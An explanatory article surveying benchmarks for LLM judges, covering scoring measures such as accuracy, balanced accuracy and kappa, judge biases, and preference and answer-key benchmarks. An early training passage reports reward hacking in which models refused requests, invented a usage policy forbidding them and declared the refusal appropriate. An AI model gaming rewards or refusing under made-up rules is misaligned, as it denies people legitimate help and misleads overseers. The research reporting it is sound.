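# Benchmarks for LLM judges: wider scenarios, harder real-world content and finer-grained scoring

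## What an LLM judge does and how it is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score, compare or check another model's output. Developers use judges to rank models, clean data sets and supply the rewards from which new models learn. To test judges, researchers run them on a judge benchmark, a set of items with known correct verdicts, and measure how often they get the verdict right. Researchers also call this testing meta-evaluation.

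### Why models grade other models

Many language model outputs, such as summaries and research reports, have no single right wording, so they can't be marked against an answer key. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, mostly count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that such counts do badly on stories and instructional texts. Human graders do better, but they are slow, expensive and not always consistent. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), expert annotation of 640 long research documents cost about 2,260 US dollars, and a developer would face a similar cost for every new batch of outputs. An LLM judge reduces both the time and the cost. It also accepts new criteria in plain language and can explain its verdict,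 as Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) add in *LLMs-as-Judges*.

What a wrong verdict costs depends on where the verdict goes. In a ranking of models, errors shift the scores. Suppose a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, the error rates in a worked example by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a share θ of a model's answers is right, the judge will on average report:

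reported score = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

The judge gives a score of 60% to a model with 50% right answers and 84% to a model with 90%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. The errors cancel only when 75% of a model's answers are right. The judge still ranks the two models correctly as long as its error rates are the same for both. A developer who knows the two error rates can invert the formula to recover θ, which is a practical reason to measure them.

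However, the rates may differ from one model to the next, and then the ranking can be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this as the reason why comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) documents a case from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, in which GPT-4, as judge, systematically favoured models from its own provider. Collecting more verdicts from GPT-4 would have measured this bias more precisely but not reduced it.

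A judge that filters data lets some bad items through and discards some good ones. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10. This strict rule discarded 112 of the 425 pairs made from one of the books, but it caught only about 71% of the faulty pairs that people had identified.

Training is the use most exposed to a judge's mistakes, because it pushes a model towards whatever the judge rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on the scores of small judges and had a stronger judge grade the results. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the training scores kept rising while the stronger judge's scores started to fall, which researchers call reward hacking. Models trained with judges that reasoned first got high scores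 from the stronger judge too, but they did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate.

### The judge as a function

In all these uses the judge does the same formal job. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Chen and colleagues:

J(q, c, y₁, …, yₖ) = (z, e)

Here q is the prompt, y₁ to yₖ are one or more responses to it, and c holds the instructions and criteria for judging, plus a reference answer if there is one. The judge outputs a verdict z and, optionally, an explanation e.

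Given three responses to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level, and why is it lower on a high mountain?", an LLM judge can score one response (pointwise judging), choose between two (pairwise judging) or rank all three (listwise judging).

| Response | States 100 °C | Names lower air pressure | Possible score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "100 °C. The air pressure is lower up there." | met | met | 9 |
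| B: "100 °C. Mountains are colder." | met | not met | 5 |
| C: "90 °C. The air pressure is lower up there." | not met | met | 4 |

A pointwise judge evaluates each response separately and might return the scores in the last column. A pairwise judge compares two responses, such as A and B, and picks A. A listwise judge compares all three and returns the order A, B, C.

The two middle columns show a finer-grained form of pointwise judging. A criterion is one stated requirement that a response meets or fails, and a rubric is a list of criteria. Many training methods need a single number. According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), they calculate it by adding up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and dividing by the sum of all positive weights. If the temperature has weight 2 and the reason has weight 1, A earns 3/3, B earns 2/3 and C earns 1/3. With equal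 weights, B and C would tie.

Li and colleagues warn that a judge's scores can't be reliably converted into comparisons, or its comparisons into rankings. A judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4, but not prefer the first when comparing them side by side. It may also prefer x to y and y to z without preferring x to z. A good result in one format is therefore only weak evidence that the same judge will do well in another.

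### Judges and reward models

A reward model also grades responses, but developers train it specifically to score their quality with a number, which they mostly use to train other models. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes reward models from prompted judges by where their criteria come from. A prompted judge's criteria are in its instructions, so a developer can change them for each task, whereas a reward model learns its criteria from its training data. A reward model also usually gives no explanation. It scores each response separately, so when two responses are compared by their scores, their order cannot affect the result.

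Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) observe in *JudgeBench* that the fields of LLM judges and reward models are converging, that a judge's preferences can serve as training rewards, and that some researchers now use text-writing models as reward models. The same benchmarks often test both kinds of model.

### The parts of a judge benchmark

Each item in a benchmark that tests the function J contains a prompt, with any instructions or criteria, and one or more responses, usually from models. It also contains a reference label, the verdict that the benchmark counts as correct. A scoring rule then turns the judge's verdicts on all the items into one score.

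A reference label is only as good as its source, and benchmarks draw on five main ones:

- Human preferences. People read two responses and pick the one they like better.
- Checkable answers. A program or an answer key sorts responses into right and wrong, and the judge has to tell them apart.
- Planted changes. The makers damage a good response in a known way, so that the original ought to win.
- Expert judgements of long outputs. Specialists grade research reports or the records of an AI agent's work.
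- Labels for single criteria. For each requirement in a rubric, someone decides whether the response meets it.

Some benchmarks mix these sources. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) took some of their 2,000 response pairs from existing human annotations and made others by having a model write or alter responses to specification. The source is still the most useful thing to know about a benchmark, because it determines what "correct" means. A judge that agrees with an answer key has found the right answer, but one that agrees with human preferences may have picked a wrong answer that people liked.

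### Errors that lean one way

Some of a judge's mistakes are random, and others are biases that depend on features of the response unrelated to its quality. Three kinds of bias come up often in this field.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the same pairs of responses in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for one position strayed from one half. This deviation ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, so Qwen chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Repeating a question in the same order does not reveal the bias, because a judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdict each time.

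Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer responses whatever their quality. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge. That is reassuring, but it comes from a single set of judging instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias varies by model family, so a remedy tuned to one provider's models may not work for another's. A plain correlation also makes it hard to tell length bias from a justified preference for responses that are longer because they are better.

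Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own output. It is especially hard to separate from answer quality, since a strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer, compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares how a judge and a panel of outside judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outsiders did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about eight percent, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard. The judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own.

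### Accuracy and consistent accuracy

The simplest scoring rule is accuracy:

accuracy = correct verdicts / all verdicts

Accuracy can also be measured for scores and rankings once the benchmark has converted them into pairwise preferences. If a judge gives response A a 9 and response B a 5, the benchmark counts that as a preference for A. On pairs with one right choice, random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%.

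Position bias makes a single run hard to trust, so many benchmarks show each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this standard practice and uses a stricter rule:

consistent accuracy = pairs with a correct verdict in both orders / all pairs

The coin-flipping judge now has to be right in both orders, so it scores about 25% (0.5 × 0.5). A judge that always picks the first response is right in exactly one of the two orders for every pair, so its average accuracy is 50% and its consistent accuracy is zero.

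The two figures are easy to confuse when a paper reports only one of them. A judge with 80% accuracy in each order can have a consistent accuracy anywhere between 60% and 80%. It gets 80% if it fails on the same pairs both times, and 60% if it never fails on the same pair twice. Xu and colleagues also report what they call optimistic accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if either run was correct, so random guessing would score 75%.

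Low consistent accuracy does not by itself prove position bias, because judges also change their verdicts for no visible reason. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models judged the same responses repeatedly at a setting that allows random variation in the output. On average, about 14% of the verdicts flipped, but the median question had a flip rate of only 4% to 6%. Most of the flips therefore came from a minority of questions, many of them on coding, writing and reasoning.

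### Balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Pairs have a useful property: the makers can put the better response first half the time, so no fixed answer scores above 50%. Criteria are different. Suppose a benchmark has 100 of them, and the responses meet 80. A judge that always answers "met" has 80% accuracy without reading anything. Balanced accuracy closes this loophole by averaging over the two kinds of item:

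balanced accuracy = ½ × (accuracy on items that meet the criterion + accuracy on items that fail it)

The lazy judge gets ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as a coin.

The choice of measure can change which judge a developer picks. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe two judges looking for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The first judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. The second caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. The second judge scores higher on plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because harmless responses are so common, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

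They have a more fundamental reason for using balanced accuracy than fairness between the classes. It determines how much a judge shrinks the true difference between two models. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives the factor by which the difference shrinks, a statistic called Youden's J. For example, the judge with error rates of 30% and 10% is correct on 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 80% and its J is 0.6, which is the factor that turned a gap of 40 points into 24. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The argument assumes that both kinds of error matter equally, but someone filtering dangerous material may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

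Cohen's kappa corrects for luck in another way. It measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the observed share of agreement. E is the share expected if each rater gave verdicts at random but used each verdict at their usual rate. For the judge that always answers "met", P and E are both 0.8, so kappa is 0. If a judge instead answers "met" 80 times in 100 and agrees with the labels on 84 items, E is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. If labels and verdicts had both split evenly, E would be 0.5, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

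Researchers disagree about how to handle this dependence on the mix of labels. Norman and colleagues make kappa their main measure because raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing judges. They argue that when the true label is known, there is no second rater whose chance agreement needs correcting for, and that kappa can fall towards zero merely because one class is rare. The disagreement is largely about what the reference label represents. Kappa suits human preferences, since each is one more opinion, but balanced accuracy seems the better choice where a criterion has a settled answer.

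### Ties

Some judging instructions require the judge to choose between two responses. Others allow a tie, and Gu and colleagues describe a version with separate verdicts for "both good" and "both bad". Each extra option changes how often a judge would be right by guessing.

On a benchmark where one response is always better, a judge that picks at random among "first", "second" and "tie" is right 33% of the time in a single run and 11% of the time in both orders of the responses. Tan and colleagues use a more lenient rule, which also accepts a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other. Under that rule, a judge that guesses, and calls a tie a share t of the time, has an expected score of (1 − t)(1 + 3t) / 4. This is 25% for a judge that never ties and 33% for one that ties a third of the time, so two judges on the same leaderboard can have different chance levels.

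Ties in the reference labels also limit what a judge can score. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), people called a tie in about 40% of comparisons, while the judges' tie rates ranged from 13% to 47%. On such labels, a judge that never calls a tie can score at most about 60%, and one that always calls a tie scores about 40% without evaluating the answers. Many researchers drop ties for this reason. When both the human and the judge named a winner in that study, they agreed 71.9% to 77.5% of the time, but chance agreement on those comparisons is 50%, so these figures are not comparable with ones that include ties.

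Consistency between orders has the same weakness. *mimeo* (2026) notes that it cannot be compared with a 50% baseline once a judge may call ties. A judge that guesses and calls a tie 80% of the time will give the same verdict after the responses are swapped in 66% of pairs (0.8² for two ties, plus 2 × 0.1² for picking the same response twice).

Pointwise scores can tie even when the judge is not offered a tie option, because a scale has a limited number of steps. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared pointwise and pairwise judging on 7,000 pairs. Pointwise scores tied on 59.8% of them and pairwise verdicts on 3.9%. A developer who wants the better of two responses has to pick at random when the scores tie, and switching to pairwise judging raised the rate of good picks from 60.5% to 80.6%. An accuracy figure that excludes tied pairs would not reflect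 the good picks lost to ties.

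## Benchmarks scored against human preferences

A preference benchmark counts a judge's verdict as correct when it matches what people chose. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and role-play. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. For example, a model writes a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the questions. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes, with ties allowed.

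### The first agreement figures

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. On the first turn, when neither verdict was a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen voter in 85% of cases, and two voters agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. Excluding ties removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, presumably the closest ones.

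It may seem odd that a model should agree with people more than people agree with each other, but GPT-4 need not be a better judge than they are. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Two random people will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always picks the popular answer will agree with a random person 90% of the time. More generally, if two people agree on a share a of pairs, the highest agreement any judge can reach with a random person lies between these limits:

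a ≤ highest possible agreement ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

When two people agree 81% of the time, the highest agreement a judge can reach with human votes is between 81% and 89%. It is 81% if people are unanimous on most pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 89% if they split by the same margin on every pair. GPT-4's 85% therefore left later judges room to improve by at most about four points on these votes.

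The figure also depends on which models wrote the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different win rates. MT-Bench has many easy pairs because it matches GPT-4 with models that voters rarely preferred. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with the visitors 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included.

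### More tasks and more everyday requests

A judge's performance on eighty chatbot questions is weak evidence of how well it will judge translations or summaries. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) therefore assembled JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench) in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. It brings together 20 existing data sets, which contain over 70,000 items with human annotations. Where possible, the 11 judges received the same instructions as the original annotators.

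The results vary so much across data sets that an average is not very informative. GPT-4o's mean kappa on the data sets with categorical labels was 0.28, the joint highest, but it scored 0.84 on one set that tests whether responses follow instructions and −0.24, worse than chance, on DICES-990, which concerns the safety of conversations. Models often refused to judge sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced such replies with random labels. Random labels pull kappa towards zero but do not explain a negative value.

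Human disagreement does not explain all the weak results. For some data sets, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single annotator matches the pooled judgement of all the annotators. On QAGS, which concerns the factual consistency of summaries, this human figure was 0.74 and GPT-4o scored 0.72. On the categorical labels of Topical Chat, a set of dialogues, GPT-4o scored 0.05 even though people broadly agreed, with a human figure of 0.58.

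On graded scales, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts'. The researchers speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features. The judges also matched people better on text written by humans than on text written by models, even though judges are mostly used to grade model output.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of requests to 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, with prompts taken mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Responses from 14 models yielded over 18,000 pairs. Because human voting on that many pairs would have been expensive, GPT-4 labeled them. For each prompt, it listed five features of a good response and then scored each response on a five-point scale. Three people checked a sample of 200 pairs, and their choices matched GPT-4's on 75.4% of the helpfulness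 pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

RMB therefore measures human preference indirectly. A judge that tends to favor the same responses as GPT-4 has an advantage, which may have helped GPT-4o, a closely related model, rank first.

The wider coverage revealed weaknesses that a single score would hide. Judges were fairly steady across the helpfulness scenarios but erratic on harmlessness. In the sex-related scenarios, some judges scored over 70% while others fell below chance. Zhou and colleagues also added a best-of-N test, in which the judge must rank the best response above every weaker one in a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 83.8% of the pairs and 70.5% of the lists right on helpfulness, and 76.4% of the pairs and 51.8% of the lists right on harmlessness. Some decline is inevitable because a list gives the judge more chances to fail.

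They also report a trade-off between the two goals, with a correlation of −0.57 between the top ten judges' rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. This figure probably overstates the trade-off. If the ten were chosen for a high combined score, a judge that is weak on one goal must be strong on the other to be included, which produces a negative correlation even if the two skills are unrelated.

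### More languages

The quickest way to test judges in other languages is to translate an English benchmark. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Translate to put RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 response pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, into 23 languages. Human reviewers removed badly translated or culturally specific items, which left about 2,870 pairs per language. The benchmark reuses the English preference labels instead of collecting new ones from speakers of each language, which assumes that translation does not change which response is better.

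Every model scored lower in other languages than in English. Prompted judges lost 3% on average, and the two other types of reward model tested lost more than 8%. Among the ten best models, the drop was smallest on reasoning, at about two points, while one reward model lost 21 points on chat. Models also gave different verdicts on the same pair in different languages.

For translation tasks, Gureja and colleagues had new human labels from professional translators, who had scored the candidate translations from 1 to 6. GPT-4o picked the better English-to-Chinese translation in 98% of pairs of the best and worst candidates, but in 80% of pairs with closer scores.

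Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argue in *MM-Eval* that translating a benchmark wholesale introduces clumsy phrasing that can sway a judge and leaves out problems specific to multilingual use, such as a response that slips into another language. Their benchmark covers 18 languages in five main subsets. Only one, with 444 chat pairs in seven languages, is based on human rankings. The others use known answers, safe and unsafe responses, or responses with foreign words inserted.

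On questions about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, which have right answers, GPT-4 scored 91.7% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 64.6%. On the chat pairs, GPT-4 scored 72.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.8%, and all twelve judges scored between 63% and 75%. Either a stronger model is hardly better at predicting what people like, or the votes are too noisy to show that it is better. In both cases, preference labels are a poor way to tell good judges from very good ones.

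MM-Eval also tests whether judges score consistently across languages. Judges score reading exercises in 122 languages, both intact and with the passage, question and answers mixed from different exercises. The gap between the scores for the two versions is smaller in languages that are rarer online. Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging, gave an intact exercise 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, calling the question "disconnected from the passage". It gave a shuffled exercise 1 in English and 5 in Amharic. A developer comparing average scores across languages could easily mistake these inconsistencies for differences in response quality.

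Some evidence suggests that judging skill carries over between languages. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, wrote 90 instructions about Korean culture and had people score the responses of 31 models. A judge's score on the English RewardBench predicted its agreement with the Korean annotators better than its knowledge of Korean did. However, the judges often failed to penalise false information and cultural misrepresentations in Korean responses, possibly because they lacked the local knowledge to notice them.

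### Images and video

Benchmarks for judging images followed the same design. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), experts annotated 5,211 pairs of responses to prompts that combine images and text. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy. Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, including tasks where the response mixes text and images, and keeps only pairs on which the experts strongly agreed. *Omni-Reward* (2025) adds audio and 3D objects and states a criterion for each choice, so the judge must predict which response people prefer by that criterion.

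Voting is much harder for video because annotators have to watch it. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested judges on questions about video collections of roughly 100 hours, too long for annotators to watch for every item. A model wrote a correct answer to each question and four worse versions with visual errors of increasing severity. In each pair, the version with the milder error counts as better. People checked a sample of 152 of the 630 pairs and agreed with the intended order 93.0% of the time. The best of 17 judges, which saw 128 frames from each collection, reached 75.4%, so disagreement among people does not explain its shortfall.

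People agree much less on questions of taste. *AVENUE* (2026) had 13 people compare edited videos with sound, and on average two of them agreed on 71.1% of pairs. The main judge agreed with a person on 67.0%. This is lower than the 75.4% in Islam and Song's work, but the gap to human agreement is much smaller. Accuracy on a preference benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

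### Five criteria and written reasons

Most of these benchmarks record one choice per pair, so they can't show why people preferred a response. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked annotators for five choices per pair, each with a reason of two or three sentences. Annotators chose which response better did what the user asked (relevance), which sounded more human (naturalness), which was more truthful, which was less harmful (safety) and which was better overall. They could call a tie on any of these.

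The benchmark starts from 125 English instructions, 100 from the chatbot test set AlpacaEval and 25 asking for a summary of a news article. The researchers and annotators translated 20 of the AlpacaEval instructions by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five models answered each instruction, giving ten pairs of responses per instruction. Fifteen annotators with native or near-native command of the languages spent about 12 minutes on each pair. They rejected 245 pairs as unsuitable, which left 2,205 pairs and 11,025 choices with reasons. Of the remaining pairs, 1,242 are in English, and the other languages have 86 to 200 each.

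In one pair, the user asks for Chris Tucker's first film. The first response correctly gives *House Party 3*. The second gives *Friday*, then changes its answer to *Panther*, which is also wrong. The annotator called a tie on relevance, naturalness and safety, but preferred the first response overall and on truthfulness, linking to a source for the truthfulness judgment. A benchmark with a single vote would have recorded only the overall preference.

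#### Accuracy and macro-F1

Twelve judges gave verdicts on all five criteria. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the annotators on 68.8% of them. The other eleven scored below the 66.0% that a judge would get by always giving the most common label. This baseline has a slight advantage because it takes its label frequencies from the test data. The bigger problem is that when one label dominates, a judge can score well on plain accuracy by always giving the same verdict, as the judge that always answers "met" did.

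Mikhailov and colleagues therefore rely mainly on macro-F1. It starts with a separate score for each of the three possible verdicts (first response, second response and tie):

F1 = 2 × times judge and annotators both gave the verdict / (times the judge gave it + times the annotators gave it)

Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. If annotators call 80 ties in 100 pairs and prefer each response 10 times, a judge that always calls a tie has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for ties and zero for the other two verdicts, which gives a macro-F1 of about 30%. A second judge might recognise 64 of the 80 ties and 6 of the 10 preferences on each side. If it splits the other 16 ties evenly between the two responses and calls a tie whenever it misses a preference, its accuracy is only 76%, but its macro-F1 is 61%. The second judge is clearly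 more useful, but it scores higher only on macro-F1.

On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4 and the most-common-label baseline scored 28.3. Gemini's lead over the baseline was 21 points, compared with about 3 points in accuracy. Nine of the twelve judges beat the baseline. The judges capture much of what people prefer, but a score of 49.4 is still far from reliable.

| Criterion | Human ties | Macro-F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Macro-F1, commonest label |
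|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 58.5 | 23.0 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 53.2 | 29.4 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 46.1 | 39.4 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 49.1 | 22.9 |

The judges rated far fewer pairs as ties than people did. On safety, where annotators rarely saw a difference, only four judges beat the baseline. In Yoruba, three judges nearly always rated one response safer and matched the annotators 6% of the time. Ties are rare in overall quality, so a developer who looked only at that would not notice this tendency.

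#### Separate criteria and requests for reasons

Judging five criteria in separate calls gave no better verdicts than judging them all in one call, which is cheaper. When the judge gave no reasons, splitting the criteria lowered macro-F1 by a negligible 0.2 points on average. When the judge had to write a reason before each verdict, splitting lowered it by 3.0 points, and every judge did worse.

Asking for reasons raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points when the judge handled all the criteria together and lowered it by 1.5 when it handled them separately. The gain came largely from the three weakest judges, which often failed to produce a readable verdict but failed less often when they wrote reasons first. Six of the other nine judges got worse. The researchers tried these variations with only one prompt per language, so a different wording might change the result. Wording did affect the rankings,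 as the same judge came first under all three tested prompts in only four of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

#### Convincing reasons for rejected verdicts

A judge's reason is useful to a developer if it helps to spot a bad verdict. To test this, Mikhailov and colleagues used a model that checks whether one text implies another to infer the preferred response from the judge's reason alone. When the judge disagreed with the annotators, the model still inferred the judge's choice about 66% of the time. In a smaller test, human readers saw the reason without the instruction or the responses. For verdicts that the annotators had rejected, the readers inferred the judge's choice from 87% of the reasons and the annotators' choice from 2%.

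A reason that fits a judge's verdict is little evidence that the verdict is right. Comparing the reason with those people wrote is more informative, because a judge's reasons covered less of what the annotators had written when it disagreed with them than when it agreed. Developers can make this comparison only where human reasons already exist.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem, because they make similar mistakes. The five best judges agreed more with one another (average kappa 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. A majority vote of the five had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The Korean study by Son and colleagues also found that pooling several large models did not beat the single best one.

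Judge errors are unlikely to explain all of these disagreements. In PRIMEAPE, one person labelled each pair and another reviewed the work, so we can't calculate how often two annotators would have agreed. The annotators' standards seem to have differed. On naturalness, they called ties in 95.1% of the French pairs and 12.8% of the Spanish ones, although both sets used almost the same instructions and the same models. A real difference in the responses could explain part of this gap, but hardly all of it. Without a figure for human agreement, we also can't tell how far 68.8% is from the highest accuracy a judge could reach.

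### What votes can show

Human votes are good evidence of what the voters like. That is the right thing to measure for a developer who wants to know which of two chatbots people will enjoy using, and an answer key could not replace the votes.

Human preferences are much weaker evidence of which answer is right. A vote on MT-Bench reflects accuracy, relevance, creativity and anything else the voter cared about, possibly including length. In PRIMEAPE, annotators who had a preference chose the longer response about 60% of the time, and most judges did so even more often. A judge can agree well with such votes and still be bad at checking answers. Zheng and colleagues saw this in GPT-4. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Showing it a reference answer reduced the failures to three.

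Careful annotation reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it. PRIMEAPE's annotators checked facts and answered a separate question about which response was more truthful. But their guidelines also required them to reject any example that needed specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking. The truthfulness labels therefore leave out claims that a diligent reader can't easily look up, which are the ones where a user most needs a reliable judge.

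### How much people disagree

According to Zhou and colleagues, people who label preferences usually agree at most 70% to 80% of the time. People also disagree when they score single responses. In the Korean study, two people scored each response from 1 to 5. Their scores matched or differed by one point in about 84% of cases, but differed by more than two points in 8%, sometimes because an annotator had rushed. When MT-Bench voters disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its explanation, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, or its explanations may just be persuasive. The PRIMEAPE results make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

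Benchmark makers can leave out contested items. Son and colleagues dropped responses on which their two annotators differed by more than one point, then built pairs only from responses with clearly high and clearly low scores. GPT-4o got 87.8% of these pairs right. This filtering makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the close calls, which make up nearly all the comparisons a judge faces between two good models. Keeping contested items makes the test more realistic, but the highest score a judge can reach is then lower and often unknown.

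A developer who wants to replace annotators with a judge also needs to know how much agreement is enough, which kappa or accuracy alone can't show. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual people instead. At least three people and the judge annotate the same 50 to 100 examples. The researchers then estimate the probability that the judge's annotation is as good as or better than that of a randomly chosen annotator, for instance by being closer to the majority. If two people prefer response A and a third prefers B, a judge that picks A has done better than the third person and as well as the other two. They use a statistical test based on these comparisons to decide whether the judge is an acceptable substitute, given that it also costs less.

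On nine of ten data sets, at least one of six models passed the test with at least one prompting technique. That is encouraging, but it counts only the best of several combinations, so developers still have to test their particular judge and prompt on their own task. The test requires several people's answers to the same item, so it could not be run on PRIMEAPE's labels.

A judge that passes can serve as one more annotator of the same kind. If the annotators share a mistaken belief, a judge that reproduces the error can still pass. Bavaresco and colleagues give the same warning about judge-human agreement in general, and recommend that researchers check the annotators' reliability as well as the judge's.

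## Benchmarks built on answers that can be checked

When a question has a right answer, benchmark makers can replace people's votes with a check, such as an answer key, a set of software tests, or an instruction that one response follows and the other ignores. The judge has to pick the correct response, even if people would prefer the other.

Tan and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that a response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and then suit the reader's taste in style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better response than "1+1=2" because it at least tries to answer the question, even though it is wrong. Style should decide only between responses that are equally good on the first two criteria.

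### Worse answers that look better

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested the first of these priorities. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of responses, in which one follows the instruction and the other departs from it. They took 100 pairs from existing preference data, after rewriting or removing any without a clear winner. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning the worse response tends to look better.

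For the largest adversarial group, the researchers took an instruction and searched the same data set for a similar but different one. They used a weak model's answer to the original instruction as the better response and the data set's own answer to the similar instruction as the worse one. The data set's answer usually came from a stronger model or a person, so the judge had to compare a plain answer to the original instruction with a polished answer to a different one. The researchers then had four judges built on ChatGPT compare each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right.

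Experts agreed on 94% of LLMBar's pairs, far more than people usually agree on preferences. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 got 93.5% of the natural pairs right but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones, where guessing gives 50%. Adding a short list of rules, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised the adversarial score to 80.8%. The best prompt also had GPT-4 write its own criteria and answer before judging, and reached 82.8%. Judges built on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon scored below 50% on the adversarial pairs. ChatGPT's low score is partly due to the filter, which had discarded the pairs ChatGPT mostly got right.

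### RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which was assembled largely from existing material, including all of LLMBar. Nearly half of its pairs test reasoning. Of these, 984 compare working code with a buggy version in six programming languages, and 447 compare a reference solution to a maths problem with a model's wrong one. Another 740 pairs test safety, where the right response is to refuse dangerous requests but answer harmless questions that contain an alarming word.

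The remaining pairs are chat responses, and some are easy to judge. One group of 100 pairs compares GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. A judge can choose correctly in these pairs by recognising the stronger model's style, without checking the content of either response.

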